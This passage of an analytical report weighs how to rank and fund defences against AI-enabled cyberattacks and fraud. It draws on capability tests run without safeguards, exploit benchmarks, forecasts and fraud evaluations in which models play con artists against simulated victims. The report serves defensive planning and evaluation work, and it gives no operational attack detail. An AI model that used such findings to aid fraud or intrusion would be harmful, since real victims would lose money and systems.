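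Several conditions made the models' task easier. AISI tested them without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the released versions. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which meant less to search but also fewer ways in. However, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

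Zero Energy is most relevant to espionage, data theft and ransomware against large firms, since all three can require an intruder to work through a defended network. SaferAI estimated that the AI of 2025 reduced expected harm in only two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large businesses. The Zero Energy result is a strong reason not to rely on that part of SaferAI's ranking. It can't show whether these attacks now gain more from AI than phishing does, because the network had no users to deceive.

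Another set of tests, run by the company Irregular, is closer to the skill that worms need. Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

"Elite" here is Irregular's highest level of difficulty and is unrelated to GovAI's definition of an elite exploit, so the zeros don't show that AI can't produce the exploit for a worm. The levels are also a rough guide to difficulty, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

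### Why success in a test is not an estimate of harm

Of the three terms in the expected-harm formula, Zero Energy supplies only a success rate, and only for one network that nobody was defending.

Using such a rate directly can produce a misleading estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues applied the 60% success rate from The Last Ones to attacks on large firms and estimated $18 billion a year in added harm from ransomware and data theft. Using Zero Energy's 100% instead would raise the estimate to $30 billion, although the test provides no new information about how many criminals would attack or how often real defenders would stop them.

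A success rate measured without defenders can also hide a difference in speed that would matter a great deal if defenders were present. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 10% chance of catching an intruder each hour. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape them about 20% of the time. One that takes GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would escape only about 1% of the time. Both models have a perfect record on Zero Energy, but the faster one would be far more dangerous here. AISI acknowledged that its earlier networks also lacked active defenders and had no penalty for setting off alerts. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to such tests.

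### Forecasts to score

Few forecasts about AI-enabled attacks have been precise enough to score. One exception is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The 67 forecasters' final combined estimate was a 4% chance, and the question resolved as "no".

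The required disruption was modest, since an outage of two hours or a loss of $1 million could be enough. AI-written phishing could count as substantial use of AI. But someone had to establish that the same attack used AI, involved a state and caused the disruption. The American attack on Venezuela's grid in January could not count, because Venezuela isn't in the G20.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The 4% forecast scores 0.0016, which is excellent, but one question is a poor test of forecasters, because the answer would have been "no" four times in five even if the true chance had been 20%.

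The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). To score this forecast, people will have to agree on how much of an attack AI must carry out before it counts as AI-powered.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and superforecasters about longer-term risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, both groups put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying these medians gives a rough chance of 16–18% by 2031. The question covers far more than attacks, though. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical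 infrastructure.

The panel's forecasts of losses reported to the FBI will be easier to check. These are the experts' medians.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about $26 billion in 2026 and $86 billion in 2031, more than the experts expect even with rapid AI progress. A high total would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible. The FBI's breakdown by crime type will be more useful for checking the rankings. Many panelists expected AI-enabled deception to drive the growth, and if they are right, losses from fraud should rise faster than losses from data breaches and ransomware.

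## Dividing testing and defence effort among attack types

The attack type to which AI could add the most harm may not be the one where defence spending would prevent the most. In the earlier invented example, AI added $200 million a year in expected harm from a worm and $60 million from phishing fraud. Suppose a government has $10 million to spend on defence. Spending it against the worm would remove 5% of the added harm, or $10 million a year, while spending it against phishing would remove 30%, or $18 million a year. The government should therefore fund the phishing defence first.

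The figure to compare across attack types is the marginal return, which is the harm that the next dollar prevents. It usually falls as spending rises, because defenders start with the measures that prevent the most harm per dollar. The table assumes that each further $10 million removes the same share of the remaining added harm.

| Spending on one attack type | Phishing harm prevented | Worm harm prevented |
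|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $18.0M | $10.0M |
| Second $10 million | $12.6M | $9.5M |
| Third $10 million | $8.8M | $9.0M |

With $30 million, the best plan is to spend $20 million on phishing and $10 million on the worm, which prevents $40.6 million in harm. Spending everything on phishing would prevent $39.4 million, and spending everything on the worm would prevent $28.5 million.

These figures count only the harm AI adds, which suits an AI developer choosing safeguards for its own model. A government should count all the harm a defence prevents, because an email filter also stops messages that people wrote without AI. If the same percentages applied to total harm with AI, the first $10 million spent would prevent $24 million in phishing losses or $15 million in worm damage.

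Analysts who protect infrastructure from terrorists have faced the same problem. In *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) proposed a five-phase method that ends by comparing the benefits and costs of possible defences. Other American methods set priorities by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond roughly to attempts, chance of success and damage per success. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that such scores can't identify the best way to divide a defence budget.

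### When a test is worth running

A test reduces harm only by improving decisions, so *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it.

Suppose a new AI ability is equally likely to add no harm or $200 million in harm, and a safeguard that costs $60 million would halve any harm. Without a test, the expected harm is $100 million. The safeguard would prevent $50 million on average, so it isn't worth buying.

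A perfect test would show which case is true. Half the time it would show no harm, and the developer would not buy the safeguard. The other half of the time it would show $200 million in harm, and the developer would spend $60 million on the safeguard to prevent $100 million in harm, a net gain of $40 million. The gain averages $20 million across the two cases, so the test is worth up to that amount.

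This figure is the expected value of perfect information. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses it as an upper bound on an experiment's value, because real experiments can give wrong answers. If the test gave the right answer 80% of the time in either case, its value would fall to $10 million. At 60% accuracy, the test would be worth nothing, because even a positive result would leave the safeguard's expected benefit no higher than its cost.

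Suppose another threat is certain to add $300 million in harm, and a $60 million safeguard would halve that too. The developer should buy this safeguard immediately, since it would prevent $150 million in harm. Measuring the threat more precisely would waste money unless the result might reverse that decision. The developer should therefore test the uncertain threat first, even though its expected harm is only a third as large.

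Brown and Cox (2011) state in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that information has no value if it can't change a decision, even if it makes predictions more accurate. This is a good reason to retire saturated benchmarks such as Cybench, because another perfect score gives a developer nothing to act on.

Tests also cost money to develop and run. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), if two evaluations are about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary. The paper also warns that no single number can capture how informative an evaluation is, so the dollar values above are more useful for deciding which tests to consider first than for setting an exact budget.

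### When attackers switch

Attackers who meet a better defence may switch to another type of attack. If phishing gangs made up for half of the $18 million by running phone scams, the phishing defence would prevent a net $9 million, less than the worm defence would.

Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against half of all companies and 50% of the time against the other half. The average is 30%, but attackers who can identify the weaker companies will succeed half the time. Cox criticises multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence partly because this leaves out such correlations. He recommends working out how attackers would best respond to each possible set of defences, then choosing the set that leaves the least harm after that response.

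Brown and Cox give an example with two possible terrorist attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one attack, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attackers can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A whenever it wouldn't, even though B's higher chance of success makes it look like the obvious attack to choose and to defend against.

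In that case, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The table shows the expected deaths that remain in this case and in two others calculated from the paper's figures.

| What the attackers can find out | Defend only against B | Split the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to change their choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
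| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is better if the attackers can learn little. A defender who doesn't know what the attackers can learn might prefer to split the budget, because the worst result would then be 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, robust optimisation, which minimises the largest expected loss across the plausible cases.

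Past success rates can also mislead defenders. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, the defender sees only the bottom row of this table.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A looks about four times as likely to succeed as B, but only because skilled attackers have mostly chosen A. Skilled and less skilled attackers would each succeed nearly twice as often with B. If the defender protected better against A and both groups switched to B, more attacks would succeed. The same could happen with cyberattacks if AI gave ordinary criminals skills that only a few groups had before, since the old success rates would reflect who used to choose each attack.

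Publishing a ranking can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine attackers who avoid the types that defenders rank highest, because defenders will be ready for them, and the types ranked lowest, because those seem unlikely to work. These attackers choose a type from the middle instead.

These examples show that ignoring attackers' choices can lead to bad decisions, but they do not show how often this happens. In cybercrime, how easily attackers can switch between attack types depends largely on their skills. A gang that runs invoice fraud could probably move to romance scams, but few gangs could move to a destructive worm without an elite exploit. Switching is therefore a bigger problem when comparing one fraud with another than when comparing fraud with worms. AI may make switching easier, because a model that can run one scam may need only new instructions to run the next.

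### Defences that work against several attack types

The comparison between phishing and the worm also changes if one defence reduces several kinds of harm. Suppose the $10 million for the worm pays for faster patching (installing software fixes), which would also block some ransomware. If it removed 10% of ransomware's $100 million in added harm as well as 5% of the worm's, it would prevent $20 million in harm in total and rank above the phishing defence.

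A defender should therefore compare defences instead of attack types, adding up the harm each defence would prevent across all the types. But the benefits of two defences can't always be added together. If faster patching and better barriers between machines would stop the same ransomware attacks, doing both might prevent little more harm than doing one.

Brown and Cox recommend putting less effort into guessing which attack is most likely and more into resilience, a system's ability to keep working or recover quickly. For example, tested backups that an intruder can't reach would limit the damage from ransomware and data-damaging worms, and would also help after a fire or an employee's mistake. Backups would do little against data theft or investment fraud, so some attack types would still need separate defences.

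### Extra weight for rare disasters

A 1% chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would consider the first worse, because the victims of an attack that large, such as a worm, would all need help at once.

An analyst can allow for this by giving each dollar lost in a disaster extra weight. In the invented example, a weight of 1.8 raises the worm defence's $10 million to $18 million, which matches the phishing defence. Decision-makers who find it hard to choose a weight can ask whether they would accept 1.8.

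A $10 billion loss from a worm is only about 0.01% of the world's yearly output, so its size alone hardly justifies a high weight. How much each victim suffers matters more. If the worm cost 10,000 large companies $1 million each, most would survive. The same sum would equal about 83,000 investment frauds at the FBI's average reported loss of $120,000, many of which could wipe out a family's savings. Extra weight for severe personal losses could therefore favour fraud prevention. The better argument for giving worms extra weight is that the dollar estimates leave out deaths, disrupted public services and other effects of simultaneous failures.

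Uncertainty about the probability is a separate reason for caution. The example assumed that AI raises the yearly chance of the worm from 1% to 3%. If AI raised it to 5% instead, the added harm would be $400 million and the worm defence would prevent $20 million of it, more than the phishing defence would prevent. A defender who followed the robust approach and considered 5% plausible would choose the worm defence. But somebody can nearly always imagine a higher probability, so the choice may depend on who sets the upper limit.

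### What researchers prioritise

In May 2026, more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including scientists, AI developers and government institutes, met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The agenda that followed lists these priorities for cyber misuse:

- Better models of how attackers might use AI, and harder tests of AI's offensive abilities.
- AI tools that favour defenders, and faster patching, including in critical infrastructure.
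- Monitoring groups of AI agents to detect coordinated misuse.
- Testing what openly released models can do after someone deliberately retrains them for harm.
- Shared reporting of serious AI-enabled incidents.

The agenda doesn't divide testing and defence effort among attack types, and its contributors didn't all agree on how to order its objectives. Its emphasis on patching makes sense because many attacks exploit known flaws. Counts of AI-assisted attacks by type are missing, but incident reports could supply them. The agenda covers protection from scams separately, as a matter of public awareness.

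### What the tests cover

Developers' published cyber tests still concentrate on software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports four tests of cyber capability, all about finding or exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses three categories of dangerous capability: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. It lists fraud instead among the harmful requests that the model should handle safely. Testing how the model handles such requests shows whether its safeguards work, but not how much a criminal would gain if they failed.

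The Shanghai AI Laboratory divides its testing similarly. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test cyber offence with hacking puzzles and automated attacks. They test persuasion separately, by measuring how far a model can shift opinions. They place social engineering for money under collusion between AI agents, one of two areas they did not update in the February edition.

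Testing has had gaps even for technical attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks did not cover some critical steps, such as combining several exploits or controlling compromised machines. AISI has since narrowed this gap by having models carry out long attacks from start to finish on simulated networks.

Tests of fraud exist, although SaferAI's 2025 review of cyber benchmarks found none for social engineering. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another. Google DeepMind has used a similar test called Money Talks. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) covers six commercial models and eight categories of fraud in Nigerian financial technology. But the two most detailed recent tests seem to give conflicting results on how much AI helps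 fraudsters.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts at AISI on *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonating executives and identity theft, using sequences of 12 requests that followed a crime from planning to expansion. Another model graded the 20,088 responses on a six-point scale. For practical usefulness, 88.5% scored one or two, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information, and 5.6% contained material a criminal could use immediately, or something more useful. That share was 22.5% for models retrained to remove their safeguards.

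Mai and colleagues concluded that the information the models provided gave fraudsters fairly little help. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether models would do the fraudster's work. Ten current models each played a seller who offers free furniture and collects a delivery fee in advance, and the same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Running all the conversations cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. One model refused every time. In conversations where the model went along with the scam, buyers who wanted to know the seller's identity paid only 21% of the time, compared with 87–92% for the other three personalities.

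The two results are compatible. Most fraudsters already know how a romance scam works but are limited by the labour of talking to victims. Tests of the information a model provides therefore miss the constraint that AI seems most likely to remove. Squire's test comes closer to measuring it, but the 61% isn't an estimate of how many real people would pay, because the simulated buyers were told to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee.

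A more informative test would compare AI with human scammers in conversations with real volunteers, who would agree to join a study of persuasion and get their money back. It would cost far more than $18, but it could change a decision that more simulated buyers might not, such as whether a developer should monitor long conversations for signs of fraud. Anthropic also used simulated targets in its test of influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for a higher risk level, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because of the simulated targets.

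An attack type with more tests isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which compares the main cyber benchmarks, distinguishes measures of capability from real-world risk. An AI's ability to exploit software flaws is easier to test than its ability to deceive people, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. This may explain much of the difference in the number of tests.

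### Spreading the effort or concentrating it

Falling marginal returns and attackers' ability to switch between attack types are both reasons to give every major type some attention. The rankings are also unreliable, so a funder who spent everything on the top-ranked type might have chosen the wrong one.

The best argument for concentration is that some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose, in the invented example, that spending $10 million or $20 million on the worm would prevent no harm, but $30 million would pay for a complete system that removed 40% of the added harm. Spending $30 million on the worm would then prevent $80 million of harm, about twice as much as the mixed plan. Expertise can also favour concentration, since one team that knows power grids well may achieve more than five that know them slightly.

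The case for spreading effort evenly across attack types is stronger for testing than for defence. A developer would probably learn more from a first credible test of fraud against real people than from a fifth test of software exploits, and the fraud test wouldn't need to be perfect to be worth its cost. A developer could start with one credible test for each major attack type, then spend the rest of its testing budget where a result is most likely to change its decisions. Defence often needs larger investments, because a patching programme that reaches only half of a company's machines still leaves an intruder a way in.
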